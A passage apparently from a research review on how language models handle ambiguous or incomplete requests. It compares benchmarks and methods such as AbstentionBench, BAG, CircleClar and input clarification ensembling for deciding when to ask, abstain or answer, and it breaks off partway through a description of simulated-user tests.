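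Both models usually tried to answer in the first turn. Only 30.5% of Claude's conversations and 31.8% of GPT-5.4's were free of wrong assumptions and of repeated or irrelevant questions. These newer models did about as well as a model that never asked and always answered for one valid reading, which would match the user in 1,142 of the 3,649 conversations (31.3%). Weighting every reading equally puts guessing at a disadvantage, but these results show little sign that newer models had started asking when it mattered. GPT-5.4 asked too many questions when Dutta and colleagues told it to ask.

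Models ask more often when the wording is visibly incomplete. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and deleted the person or thing each was about, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They gave both versions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The models asked for the missing information, or occasionally declined to answer, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions, with each model close to a third. That is many times the rate on AmbigQA, where the gap is often harder to see. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and instructions differed. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from asking.

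The models answered the other two-thirds of the incomplete questions, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% of the answers to the complete versions. Disclosing these guesses would have made them safer, but only 27 of the 471 answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained expressions such as "I think" about as often as wrong answers to complete ones, so a user could not have spotted the guesses from their tone.

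The study also nearly missed the clarifying questions. Its two raters were supposed to label a reply that only asked for information as an abstention, but when Sadi and colleagues checked the labels, they found that the raters had marked such replies as answers, usually incorrect ones. Both raters had made the same mistake, so they had agreed with each other very well. Sadi and colleagues relabelled 238 replies to incomplete questions, nearly every clarifying question or refusal in that part of the data.

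### AbstentionBench and its labelling rule

Other tests give credit for clarifying questions but count them together with abstentions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some contain a false premise, and others leave out necessary information, such as the dog's weight in "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The main score, recall, is the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

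The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, had average recalls between 43% and 71%. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics. One of them, s1.1, received only the final sentence of a word problem, "How many bolts in total does it take?" It wrote in its reasoning that it needed more context and that the question might be about the Golden Gate Bridge, then answered 1,000,000.

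Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly. A model abstains on an underspecified request if it asks for clarification or offers a balanced statement that covers several perspectives. It can also abstain on an ambiguous request by answering every reading, provided it acknowledges the ambiguity. A reply that gave the right actor for both *Jungle Book* films could therefore count as an abstention, even though the user would have the answer they wanted. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, applied these rules and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

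The benchmark includes the question "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?", which refers to an American college sports competition. Qwen2.5 32B, the model with the highest recall, replied that each team's history differs and asked which team the user meant. This reply counts as a correct abstention, and so would "I don't know." But Qwen's question lets the user name a college and get a date, whereas "I don't know" would leave the user to work out what was wrong with the request.

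The rule also gives credit for asking when asking is the wrong choice. Another question comes with a passage about annual events at the University of Chicago and asks what happens there every February. The passage mentions nothing in February, and Qwen2.5 correctly said so. A request for clarification would have scored just as well, even though the user's reply could not have put a February event into the passage. A model could therefore match Qwen2.5's average recall of 71% whether it always asked or never did.

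### Premature closure in medical questions

Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis or plan before they have enough information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models for this error: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. They first deleted the correct option from 495 multiple-choice questions in two medical exam datasets and mixed these with intact questions. The instructions allowed abstention, but the models chose a wrong option in 53% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Adding a rule that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident lowered the average from about 70% to 48%.

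That experiment tests abstention, since no fact about the patient would restore the missing option. Much of the abstention on such questions can also come from general caution or ignorance of the subject instead of good judgement, so the rate can mislead unless it is compared with the rate when the correct option is present. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Arctic science with eight more recent models. ChatGPT Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions with no correct option, but also on 63% when the correct option was present. Across the eight models, deleting the correct answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average.

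Handler and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to testing whether models ask. They used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for which physicians wrote scoring criteria. On average, the models responded inappropriately in 30% of them. In the 181 conversations that lacked necessary context but showed no sign of danger, the rate ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1. In the 180 that lacked context and might be urgent, it ranged from 5% to 36%.

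The two groups had different pass criteria, so comparing their results does not show that models notice missing information when the stakes are high. A model failed a low-risk case if it answered directly without seeking clarification, and an urgent case if it gave advice without appropriately directing the patient to care. A model that never asked anything and told every worried patient to go to hospital could therefore pass the urgent group and fail the low-risk one. Only the low-risk figures measure whether models ask, and they suggest that even the best model sought clarification in at most about a quarter of the cases where physicians thought it needed more context.

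The instructions may have made this worse, because the standard prompt called for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". A safety prompt instructed the models to express uncertainty if they lacked information and to recommend immediate care in possible emergencies, but it did not mention asking questions. It lowered the overall failure rate by only four to eight points. When a patient described recurrent hand tremors with little context, Grok 3 first responded with a long list of possible causes. Under the safety prompt, it mostly referred the patient to a clinician, and its score against the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75. Handler and colleagues do not mention any question to the patient in their account of the better reply.

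A third set contained 191 requests that physicians had designed to provoke unsafe answers, and the models failed 78% of the time. One request described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home. That request isn't missing any important information, and the right response is to object. The term "premature closure" covers failures to ask, abstain, refuse and refer, so only some of the reported rates are relevant to clarification. GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, produced the main labels, although Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the replies and mostly agreed.

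### The question and the reply

A test that stops after the first response gives good and bad questions the same credit. A model could ask the owner of the dog on prednisone "Can you tell me more?", "How old is she?" or "How much does she weigh?" Su and Cardie count all three as clarifying questions, and AbstentionBench counts them as abstentions, but only the last asks for the number that determines the dose.

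Even the right question helps only if the model uses the reply correctly, and the test ends before the owner replies. If the dog weighs 20 kilograms, the prescribed dose is 100 milligrams, but a model that would have calculated 10 milligrams from that weight scores as well as one that would have calculated 100.

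## Experiments that give a model all three actions

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers use this variation to decide what the model should do. If ten answers to the snake question all name Scarlett Johansson, the model's uncertainty is low. If they name several people, the model may be switching between the two films, or it may be guessing because it lacks information about the casts.

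Asking the user a question helps only if the model is switching between films. If the model lacks knowledge, *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a document search, more reasoning or a stronger model. If none of those is available, the model should abstain. The methods below try to tell the causes apart by prompting alone, whereas Baidya's PassiveQA trains a model to choose among the three actions.

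### INTENT-SIM

INTENT-SIM, which Zhang and Choi introduced in 2023, measures how much a user's possible replies to a clarifying question vary. The model writes the question, then plays the user and writes ten replies. A smaller model groups the replies that mean the same thing. INTENT-SIM then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread that is 0 when all the replies fall into one group and highest when they divide evenly among the groups.

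When asked "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. The user meant awards won in 80% of the simulated replies, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. For a request to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, the replies split 60% to 40% between the back of a car and a storage chest. That split gives a higher entropy of 0.97 bits, so a clarifying question is more warranted for the translation.

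Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM by letting it choose a fixed share of requests to clarify. Clarifying a random 10% of requests would, on average, bring 10% of the improvement from clarifying all of them. With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, clarifying the 10% that INTENT-SIM chose brought 17% of that improvement, and clarifying the 30% it chose brought 49%. Choosing requests by the spread of the model's own answers worked equally well in that test.

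Across six combinations of model and task, INTENT-SIM ranked a request that would benefit from clarification above one that wouldn't between 50% and 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. It was still the best method in four of the six. It has no option to abstain, and the entropy doesn't indicate whether the model could use the user's reply. A model that can't name the cast of either *Jungle Book* film can simulate users who mean different films as easily as a model that can name both casts.

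### Belief-Augmented Generation

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, published a method in May 2026 that covers all three actions. Belief-Augmented Generation (BAG) shows the model a sample of its own answers and lets it reason about them:

1. The model answers the question ten times, without seeing its earlier answers.
2. It then receives a prompt with the question and all ten answers. The prompt tells it to answer if they agree, to ask if they reflect different readings that the user could choose between, and to abstain if they contradict each other on the facts.
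3. The model chooses an action and writes the response that the user will see.
4. If it asked a question, it samples ten new answers after the user's reply and either answers or abstains. The prompt tells it to answer if more than 70% of them agree.

When Qwen3-14B received the question "Who plays the queen on game of thrones?", its sampled answers included Emilia Clarke, who plays Daenerys Targaryen, and Lena Headey, who plays Cersei Lannister. The model asked which queen the user meant and gave those two characters as examples. The user meant Margaery Tyrell, who was not one of the examples. Nine of the ten new answers correctly named Natalie Dormer, and the model gave her name as its final answer.

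Baan and colleagues tested six models on 1,832 AmbigQA questions, 58.5% of them ambiguous. For each ambiguous question, they randomly chose one reading as the user's meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user and graded the answers. As the user, it revealed the correct answer in only 0.7% of its replies, but it could be less helpful than a person. For example, the simulated user who asked "What is the dog called in midsomer murders?" wanted to know the breed. When the model asked which of the show's two detectives the user meant, the simulated user replied "I don't know", but a real user might have said that they wanted the breed.

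The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the second column, the models received the annotators' rewritten question, which makes the interpretation explicit. In the third, they received instructions about the three actions but no sampled answers. The last three columns are versions of BAG. Prompt 1 is the simplest, prompt 2 separates asking from abstaining more sharply, and prompt 3 tells the model to group the answers and propose an interpretation for each group.

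| Model | Immediate answer | Reading spelled out | Instructions only | BAG, prompt 1 | BAG, prompt 2 | BAG, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 42.8 | 41.7 |
| OLMo2-13B | 45.3 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 55.1 |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7 | 25.2 | 29.5 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 60.2 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 63.8 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
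| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 68.4 |

For every model, all three versions of BAG scored higher than both immediate answers and instructions alone. The wording of the prompt made a large difference to some models. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 60.2% with the simplest prompt and 40.8% with the most elaborate one.

### How much of the gain comes from abstaining

These percentages exclude every question on which the model abstained. Suppose Qwen3-14B answers 1,000 questions and gets 401 right. If it instead abstained on 371 of the 599 it got wrong, it would have 401 right answers out of 629, or 63.8%. Its score would rise from the figure in the first column of the table to the one in the fourth, but no more users would get a right answer. Avoiding 371 wrong answers has some value, but that value comes from abstaining rather than asking.

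Baan and colleagues found that abstaining was the main source of the gain for the two Qwen3 models, while the three actions contributed more evenly for Gemini. The second column of the table helps explain the difference. Spelling out the reading raises accuracy by 9.6 points for Gemini, but by only 2.7 for Qwen3-14B and 0.6 for Qwen3-8B, so the Qwen3 models usually lack the fact they need even when the user's meaning is clear.

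Asking a question can produce better results than those in the second column. Zhang and Choi found that a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 50.9% of AmbigQA questions correctly after a clarifying question and reply, but 45.2% when it received the rewritten question instead. They attribute this to the awkward wording of the rewrites. The 5.7-point difference is too small to account for Qwen3-14B's gain of 23.7 points.

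The models also differ in how much a user's reply reduces the variation in their answers. After the user answered a clarifying question, the entropy of the sampled answers fell by 54% for Gemini, 18% for Qwen3-14B and 1.7% for OLMo3-7B.

Some of the abstentions come after the user has replied to the model's question. With prompt 3, Qwen3-14B scored 42.6% without a second round of sampling and 60.4% with one. Since the model can only answer or abstain in the second round, most of the increase probably comes from abstaining. Abstaining at this point is a poor outcome for the user, who has replied and still gets no answer. The score does not include the user's effort, so this case counts the same as an immediate abstention.

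By default, the models asked or abstained on only about 3% of the questions. With Gemini, the instructions alone raised the score from 59.1% to 67.4%. The sampled answers added at most 2.4 points and required generating ten extra answers and using a longer prompt. A short description of the three actions may therefore give a strong model most of the benefit with little extra computation.

Even the improved accuracy can be too low for answering to be worthwhile. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2, and abstaining scores 0, a model must be right more than two-thirds of the time to gain from answering. Qwen3-14B, at 63.8% accuracy, averages −0.09 points per answer, so its users would be slightly better off if it never answered. Gemini, at 69.8%, averages 0.09.

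### Mistaking ignorance for ambiguity

BAG separates easy questions from hard ones fairly well. When the models had to answer every question immediately, they were sometimes two or three times as accurate on the questions BAG would answer directly as on those where it would abstain. Without the sampled answers, the models' choices had little relation to how much their answers varied.

BAG is much worse at deciding between asking and abstaining. The questions on which it asked for clarification were ambiguous 51% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. Since 58.5% of all questions were ambiguous, the worst of these results is no better than choosing at random.

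One reason is that a model can invent a reading to explain its own errors. When its sampled answers named different actors for the same character, a model sometimes made up several adaptations of the film and asked which one the user meant. Prompt 3 encourages this because it requires a reading for each group of answers, and the models can nearly always produce one. Baan and colleagues argue that such a question is still better than a wrong answer, but acknowledge that it may confuse the user.

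The sampled answers are more informative when they include the assumptions behind them. A phrase such as "in the US" or "the FIFA World Cup" shows which reading of the question an answer belongs to, whereas a bare name or date does not. When Baan and colleagues limited the samples to one sentence, they lost much of this context, and Qwen3-14B's score with prompt 1 fell from 63.8% to 52.6%. Some of the smaller models did better with the shorter samples, perhaps because they had less text to analyse.

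### CircleClar

Tang and colleagues published CircleClar in October 2026 to estimate model ambiguity, the number of correct answers that a particular model can give. It tests each possible reading before counting it. If W(x) is the set of all correct answers to a question x, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, the set to be counted is

$$M(x) = \{\,y \in W(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0\,\}$$

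In practice, the probability must be more than negligible, since a language model gives almost any text some tiny chance.

Tang and colleagues use "clarification" to mean a rewritten question that has only one reading, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" They set three conditions for a valid one:

- Uniqueness: it has exactly one correct answer.
- Faithfulness: that answer is also a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" has one answer, but it is not an answer to the question about the snake.
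- Answer equivalence: two clarifications with the same answer count as one, however different their wording.

Each clarification leads to a single correct answer, and clarifications that lead to the same answer are equivalent. If every correct answer also has at least one clarification, then each answer matches exactly one group of equivalent clarifications. A system can therefore count the readings that matter by counting the correct answers.

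This way of counting is consistent with the value of information, because a clarifying question is worth asking only if the reply could change the answer. AmbigQA has six rewrites of "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", but the answer is always either Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced it, or Bonnie Tyler, who recorded it. A clarifying question that separated all six rewrites would be more detailed than necessary.

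The definition also allows unrelated questions. "Who voiced Samantha in the film Her?" would be a valid clarification of the snake question, since its only answer is Scarlett Johansson. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this but say that it doesn't happen in practice, because the model is given the original question when it writes each clarification.

CircleClar checks whether the model can go from an answer to a clarification and back again:

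1. The model lists all plausible answers to the original question, six times over. CircleClar pools the lists and merges answers that mean the same.
2. For each answer on the pooled list, the model writes a clarification that should have that answer and no other.
3. The model answers the clarification ten times, without being shown the original answer.
4. CircleClar keeps the answer if it is the most common of the ten replies and appears in at least six of them.

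Suppose a model lists Sterling Holloway, Scarlett Johansson and Ben Kingsley, who voiced the panther in the 2016 film. For Kingsley, it might write the question "Who voiced Kaa the snake in the 2016 film?" If it then answers "Scarlett Johansson" in most of its ten attempts, CircleClar drops Kingsley, leaving two answers. The procedure takes 6 model calls plus 11 for each listed answer, or 39 in this example, not counting the calls that compare answers.

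### What the check adds

Tang and colleagues compared CircleClar with asking a model once to list all plausible answers. They used AmbigQA-HQ, their corrected set of 100 questions. A model's reference set contained each answer that the model gave at least nine times out of ten when given the correct rewritten question. Precision is the share of a method's answers that are in the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the method finds.

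| Model | Precision, one list | Precision, CircleClar | Recall, one list | Recall, CircleClar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39.9% | 72.8% | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.3% | 81.9% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.2% | 80.9% | 68.6% | 67.6% |

The check removes many false answers from the smaller models' lists but has little effect on GPT-5.5, which lists fewer of them. It also helps weak models avoid treating unambiguous questions as ambiguous. On 100 questions with only one correct answer, CircleClar with Qwen3-4B returned only that answer 68% of the time, compared with 48% for a single list. With GPT-5.5, both methods did so 84% of the time.

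GPT-5.5 scored higher with an adapted version of ICE than with CircleClar, 77.9 against 68.9 on a combined measure of precision and recall. ICE is an older method that writes several clarifications first and then answers each. Tang and colleagues had tuned ICE's threshold for each model and dataset, which gave it some advantage. But writing the clarifications first may also help a strong model find answers it would miss if it started from the original question.

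### CircleClar's rule against other methods

CircleClar applies the counting rule to the answers that passed the check. The model abstains if there are none, answers if there is one and asks if there are two or more. Tang and colleagues compared these choices with those from BAG and from two prompts that let the model choose an action directly. One prompt gave general advice on when to answer, ask and abstain. The other explained the counting rule and told the model to apply it without listing any answers.

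They calculated each method's accuracy separately for cases where the right action was to answer, ask or abstain, then averaged the three figures. A method that always chooses the same action scores 33% on this measure. CircleClar had the highest score in most settings. Explaining the rule in a prompt gave little consistent improvement over the general advice. BAG scored close to 33% in most settings.

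BAG's poor result counts less against it because Tang and colleagues defined the right action by their own counting rule. They applied the rule to each model's reference set, which they had built with a stricter version of CircleClar's check. BAG's instructions instead let a model ask about an ambiguous question even if it can answer only one reading. The comparison therefore measures how well each method follows the counting rule. It does not show which method would have given users more correct answers, because nobody replied to the clarifying questions.

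A method can also choose the right action for the wrong reason. If it lists two false answers to a question for which the model knows two correct ones, it will ask, as the rule requires, but its question may offer the user readings that don't exist. Tang and colleagues therefore compared CircleClar with ICE and other methods that produce lists, scoring first the action alone and then the action and answers together. No method was consistently best on the action alone. When the answers also had to be right, CircleClar was generally best on AmbigQA-HQ, but results were more mixed on the original AmbigQA.

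### Weaknesses of the counting rule

The rule gives every answer equal weight, which Tang and colleagues list as a limitation. A model that can answer for both films asks which one the user means, even if 99% of people who ask about the snake mean the 2016 film. In that case, with 90% accuracy and a penalty of 2 for errors, asking adds less than 3% of the value of a right answer.

The rule can also lead to the opposite mistake, answering when the model shouldn't, which can be more serious. Under the rule, a model that can answer for only one film answers at once, even if most users mean the other. If only 40% mean the film it can answer for, that answer is worth −0.92 on average with the same accuracy and penalty. The rule also doesn't account for how much harm a wrong answer would do.

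A designer could fix part of this by estimating how likely each reading is and using the value-of-information formula instead of a count. How often each answer appears in the model's samples is an obvious estimate, but it partly reflects what the model knows best, which may not be what users mean. AmbigQA cannot be used to check the estimate because, as Baan and colleagues point out, nobody knows what the original searchers meant.

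CircleClar can also miss a reading that the model can answer. GPT-5.5's recall was 67.6%, so it missed about a third of the answers it could reliably give when the reading was spelled out. If the list includes only one of two such answers, the model answers without asking under the rule, and the user does not learn that the question had another reading.

The check cannot catch an error that the model repeats consistently. If a model wrongly names Ben Kingsley as the voice of the snake in the 2016 film every time it reads the clarification, that answer will pass. If no other answer passes, the model gives the wrong name without asking a question. If Sterling Holloway also passes, the model asks which film the user means, and anyone who replies "the 2016 one" still gets a wrong name. BAG has the same weakness, since ten identical wrong answers look like certainty, and Li and colleagues exclude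 confident errors from the scope of their method.

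## Experiments on supplying missing context without asking

A model that receives an incomplete request can often fill the gap itself. It has several ways to do this, which lead to different replies to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?":

- It can use the earlier conversation, or notes saved from past ones. If the user has said that the children just watched the 2016 film, it answers "Scarlett Johansson".
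- It can retrieve documents. A search finds the cast lists of both films, so the model can now answer for either, but it still has to choose one.
- It can answer several readings at once: "Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film."
- It can answer under a stated assumption: "Assuming you mean the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson."

### Earlier conversation and memory

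Earlier messages can clarify a request that looks incomplete on its own. "And in 2018?" is clear if the user has just asked about a company's revenue in 2019. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases in PACIFIC, a dataset of conversations about financial reports, as well as the reverse, where a question looks precise but details in the report make it ambiguous.

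If the conversation contains no clue to the missing context, the model has to guess. Dutta and colleagues found that when models guessed wrong, they tended to pick the best-known option, such as the American version over the British one or a film over a radio programme. They also gave the first or latest event when the user meant one in between.

Using memory to fill in missing context raises a further problem when that context is personal. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of disability and AI assistants, describes an inferred disability as a disclosure the user never made, and recommends showing such inferences to the user. Even a diagnosis the user has mentioned is a poor basis for assumptions, because people with the same condition have different needs. Asking about disability does not solve the problem, since none of the study's participants wanted an assistant to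 do so. The study instead recommends acting on the needs users state and making them easier to state.

### Retrieved documents

Su and Cardie repeated their AmbigQA tests with Wikipedia passages added to the prompt. The average accuracy of the ten models rose from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie attribute the smaller gain on ambiguous questions to "missing intent rather than missing knowledge".

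The passages also made models ask fewer clarifying questions. On ambiguous questions, the share of replies that asked one fell for eight of the ten models and stayed the same for the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from about 13 clarifying questions in 575 replies to 2, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 28 to 14. These counts are small and the judge was inconsistent, but no model asked more often. Some of the questions they stopped asking were unnecessary, since Haiku's asking rate on unambiguous questions fell from 5.4% to 0.5%.

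Su and Cardie suggest that models take the presence of passages as a sign that a question is answerable. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. When it judged whether questions were ambiguous, passages raised its accuracy on unambiguous questions from 38% to 64% but lowered it on ambiguous ones from 80% to 62%. The explanation doesn't fit all ten models, though, since four became better at recognising ambiguous questions when given passages.

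In principle, searching should help a model detect ambiguity, because a search about the snake can turn up a film that the model had missed. But the search can't show which film the user meant, because the cast lists are the same whoever is asking. Only a document about the user, such as a message or a viewing history, could show that.

The same problem affects deep research agents, which search the web at length and write reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied how three junior researchers reworded their queries after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the original. This was most often the scope, such as a period or population (45%), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

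Wen and colleagues then removed such details from test queries or made them vaguer, and gave both versions to three agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4. Without the details, the reports met fewer of the original query's requirements. But for the two agents whose citations they could check, the cited documents supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked every citation would not have discovered that the report answered the wrong question. The agents' searches also relied less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training, so the agents guessed much of the missing context before they retrieved any documents.

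### Input clarification ensembling

A model can also write clarifications for its own use, without showing them to the user. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, used this to separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous request from uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge. In their method, ICE, one model writes several clarifications of a request, such as "in the 1967 film" and "in the 2016 film", and the answering model responds several times to each clarified version. Tang and colleagues later compared ICE with CircleClar.

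If Y is the answer and C the clarification, the entropy of all the answers together splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = I(Y;C) + \mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y \mid C)\big]$$

The term I(Y;C) measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, and Hou and colleagues treat it as the uncertainty due to ambiguity. The other term is the average spread of answers within each clarification. This spread remains after the meaning is settled, so the paper attributes it mainly to missing knowledge.

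Suppose a model always answers "Sterling Holloway" for the 1967 film and "Scarlett Johansson" for the 2016 film. With the two clarifications weighted equally, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it due to ambiguity. Another model might name each actor half the time, regardless of which film is specified. Its total entropy is also 1 bit, but all of it comes from not knowing the casts.

Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, the method ranked an ambiguous question above an unambiguous one 71.7% of the time, compared with about 55% when questions were ranked by the total entropy of their answers. The figure rose to 89.8% with the annotators' clarifications, so the main weakness was in finding the possible interpretations of a question. On instructions that Hou and colleagues had made ambiguous in obvious ways, the method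 reached 81.3% with clarifications written by GPT-3.5 itself.

Like BAG and CircleClar, the method can't detect wrong answers that a model repeats consistently.

### Answering several readings at once

When a request has only a few possible readings, the model can answer each one. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to list up to five readings with an answer for each. They used questions about a passage (the Abg-CoQA dataset) and requests that the model must turn into database queries (Ambrosia). One database request is for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, where the budget might apply to both genres or only to the thrillers.

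For ambiguous requests, the training reward was the share of the correct answers that the model found. For unambiguous requests, it was the share of the model's answers that were correct. If a request has two correct answers, a list with one of them earns 0.5, and a list with both plus a false one earns the full 1. If a request has only one correct answer, adding one alternative to it halves the reward.

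The table shows how often each model's list covered every correct answer to an ambiguous request, and how often its answers to unambiguous requests were correct. All the untrained models received instructions to list the readings.

| Model | Passages: all answers covered | Databases: all answers covered | Passages: correct share when unambiguous | Databases: correct share when unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
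| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 45.5% | 3.8% | 40.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, untrained | 45.5% | 18.3% | 42.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 14.5% | not tested | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | not tested | 16.0% | not tested | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 61.0% | 74.1% | 40.7% | 74.7% |

On the database requests, the trained model did far better than much larger ones. It also covered every answer for 49% of the requests in a second database collection that it had not trained on. But on unambiguous questions about passages, more than half of its answers were wrong or unnecessary, and training had not reduced that share. Lists can also contain redundant readings, as in one published reply to the film request, where four of the five readings meant the same thing.

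In a sample of lists, human raters judged that the interpretation stated with each answer matched it about 90% of the time, even when the answer was wrong. A user who sees the label "budget applies only to thrillers" can reject that answer without being able to read the database query.

Saparina and Lapata also sampled ten answers from the untrained model. On the ambiguous database requests, the ten answers never covered every reading, because the model kept returning to the same one. Methods such as BAG, which rely on sampled answers to reveal the different readings, may therefore miss some of them.

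### Lists compared with questions

Two studies compare listing answers with asking, and they reach different results. Saparina and Lapata had a model ask a clarifying question, used a larger model to write every reply a user might give, and had the first model answer each reply. The best version of this method covered every correct answer for 55.3% of ambiguous passage questions and 63.4% of ambiguous database requests. Their trained model's lists did so for 61.0% and 74.1%.

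However, they had trained that model to list readings, not to ask. Without that training, listing readings did better on passages, and asking clarifying questions did better on databases. The measure also favours lists because it gives credit for answering other users' readings, while a real user gives one reply and needs only one answer.

Berant and colleagues scored only the answer that one simulated user received. They drew the user's meaning at random from the possible readings, and if the model gave several answers, the user picked the relevant one. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model, scored out of 100 by word overlap with the correct answer.

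| Response | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, unambiguous | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 14.3 | 35.6 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Several answers | 15.7 | 33.8 | 54.6 | 63.3 |
| One question, then one answer | 16.3 | 31.9 | 62.7 | 68.9 |

On PACIFIC's ambiguous questions, asking raised the score by about ten points and listing by about two. On AmbigQA neither helped much, probably because the model had to answer from memory and often lacked the facts. Both made answers to unambiguous questions worse, so neither is a good default for every request.

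Berant and colleagues also penalized responses for the effort they demand of the user. They deducted 0, 2 or 20 points for a clarifying question and 0.1, 0.7 or 5 points for each word of the final answer, so a 20-word list loses 2 points at the lowest penalty and 100 at the highest. The range is meant to reflect differences between settings, since a list that is easy to skim on a large screen is tedious when a voice assistant reads it aloud. Untrained models adapted poorly to the penalties. Gemini 3 Flash gave several answers in 67% of conversations at the lowest penalty per word and in 58% at the highest.

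Dutta and colleagues treat each answer in a list as a separate assumption, so a reply that names both snake actors always contains a wrong assumption, even though every user would find the right name in it. This standard seems too harsh for two names but more reasonable for two long reports. Neither comparison had real users choose between the formats, and Saparina and Lapata say it is an open question which one people prefer.

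### Stated assumptions

A question takes up the user's time even when the model would have guessed correctly, and a list takes time to read. An unstated assumption adds nothing to read, but it hides any mistake from the user, who could correct it. Stating the assumption adds only a few words, but it helps only if the user reads them and can tell when the assumption is wrong.

Dutta and colleagues found part of this trade-off when they told GPT-5.4 to ask about ambiguous AmbigQA questions. Wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83. Final accuracy fell slightly, from 63.5% to 59.8%. This comparison makes guessing look safer than it is, because the simulated user noticed and corrected wrong assumptions.

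Stated assumptions can also be too common to be a reliable warning of errors. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), language agents turned engineers' briefs into specifications for design software. In one condition, the agents noted an assumption for five of the six wrong specifications, but also for 19 of the 41 right ones. An engineer who checked only the specifications with a stated assumption would have caught all but one of the errors by reading about half of the total, but most of the warnings would have been false alarms. When the agents could ask questions, they made none of these six errors, but they also asked 45 questions about tasks whose briefs were already complete.

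*SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that its models may do better to make an assumption the user can correct than to ask a trivial question. The rule makes an exception for mistakes that are hard to undo, such as sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse.

### What a model can find and what only the user knows

A model should try inference first when the missing fact is recorded somewhere it can look. For example, a legal assistant that needs to know how long a user has been employed should check an attached contract before asking for the start date. Checking the contract is quicker than asking, and the contract may be more accurate than the user's memory.

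Preferences and intentions are different, because often nobody has written them down. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, even when an assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways. A more capable model doesn't solve this, since it may be able to carry out every reading well.

Many requests need both kinds of information. If a user says "Send the report to Sam" and the address book contains two Sams, the model can check which of them works on the project. If only one does, a question would probably waste the user's time. If both do, searching the address book further won't help, and the model should ask because it can't unsend an email.

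## Dialogue tests with simulated users

Testing whether a clarifying question helps requires someone to answer it. Recruiting people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so researchers usually rely on simulated users, as in the tests of REVOIR and BAG. The scores depend heavily on how the simulated user behaves and what the researchers count.

### The standard procedure

Most of these tests have four steps:

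1. Researchers take a complete request with a known correct answer and remove a fact that the answer depends on.
2. They give the complete request to a simulated user, usually a second language model, and tell it to reveal the fact only if the tested model asks for it.
3. The tested model receives the incomplete request and either asks or answers. After a question, the simulated user replies and the model chooses again, up to a fixed number of turns.
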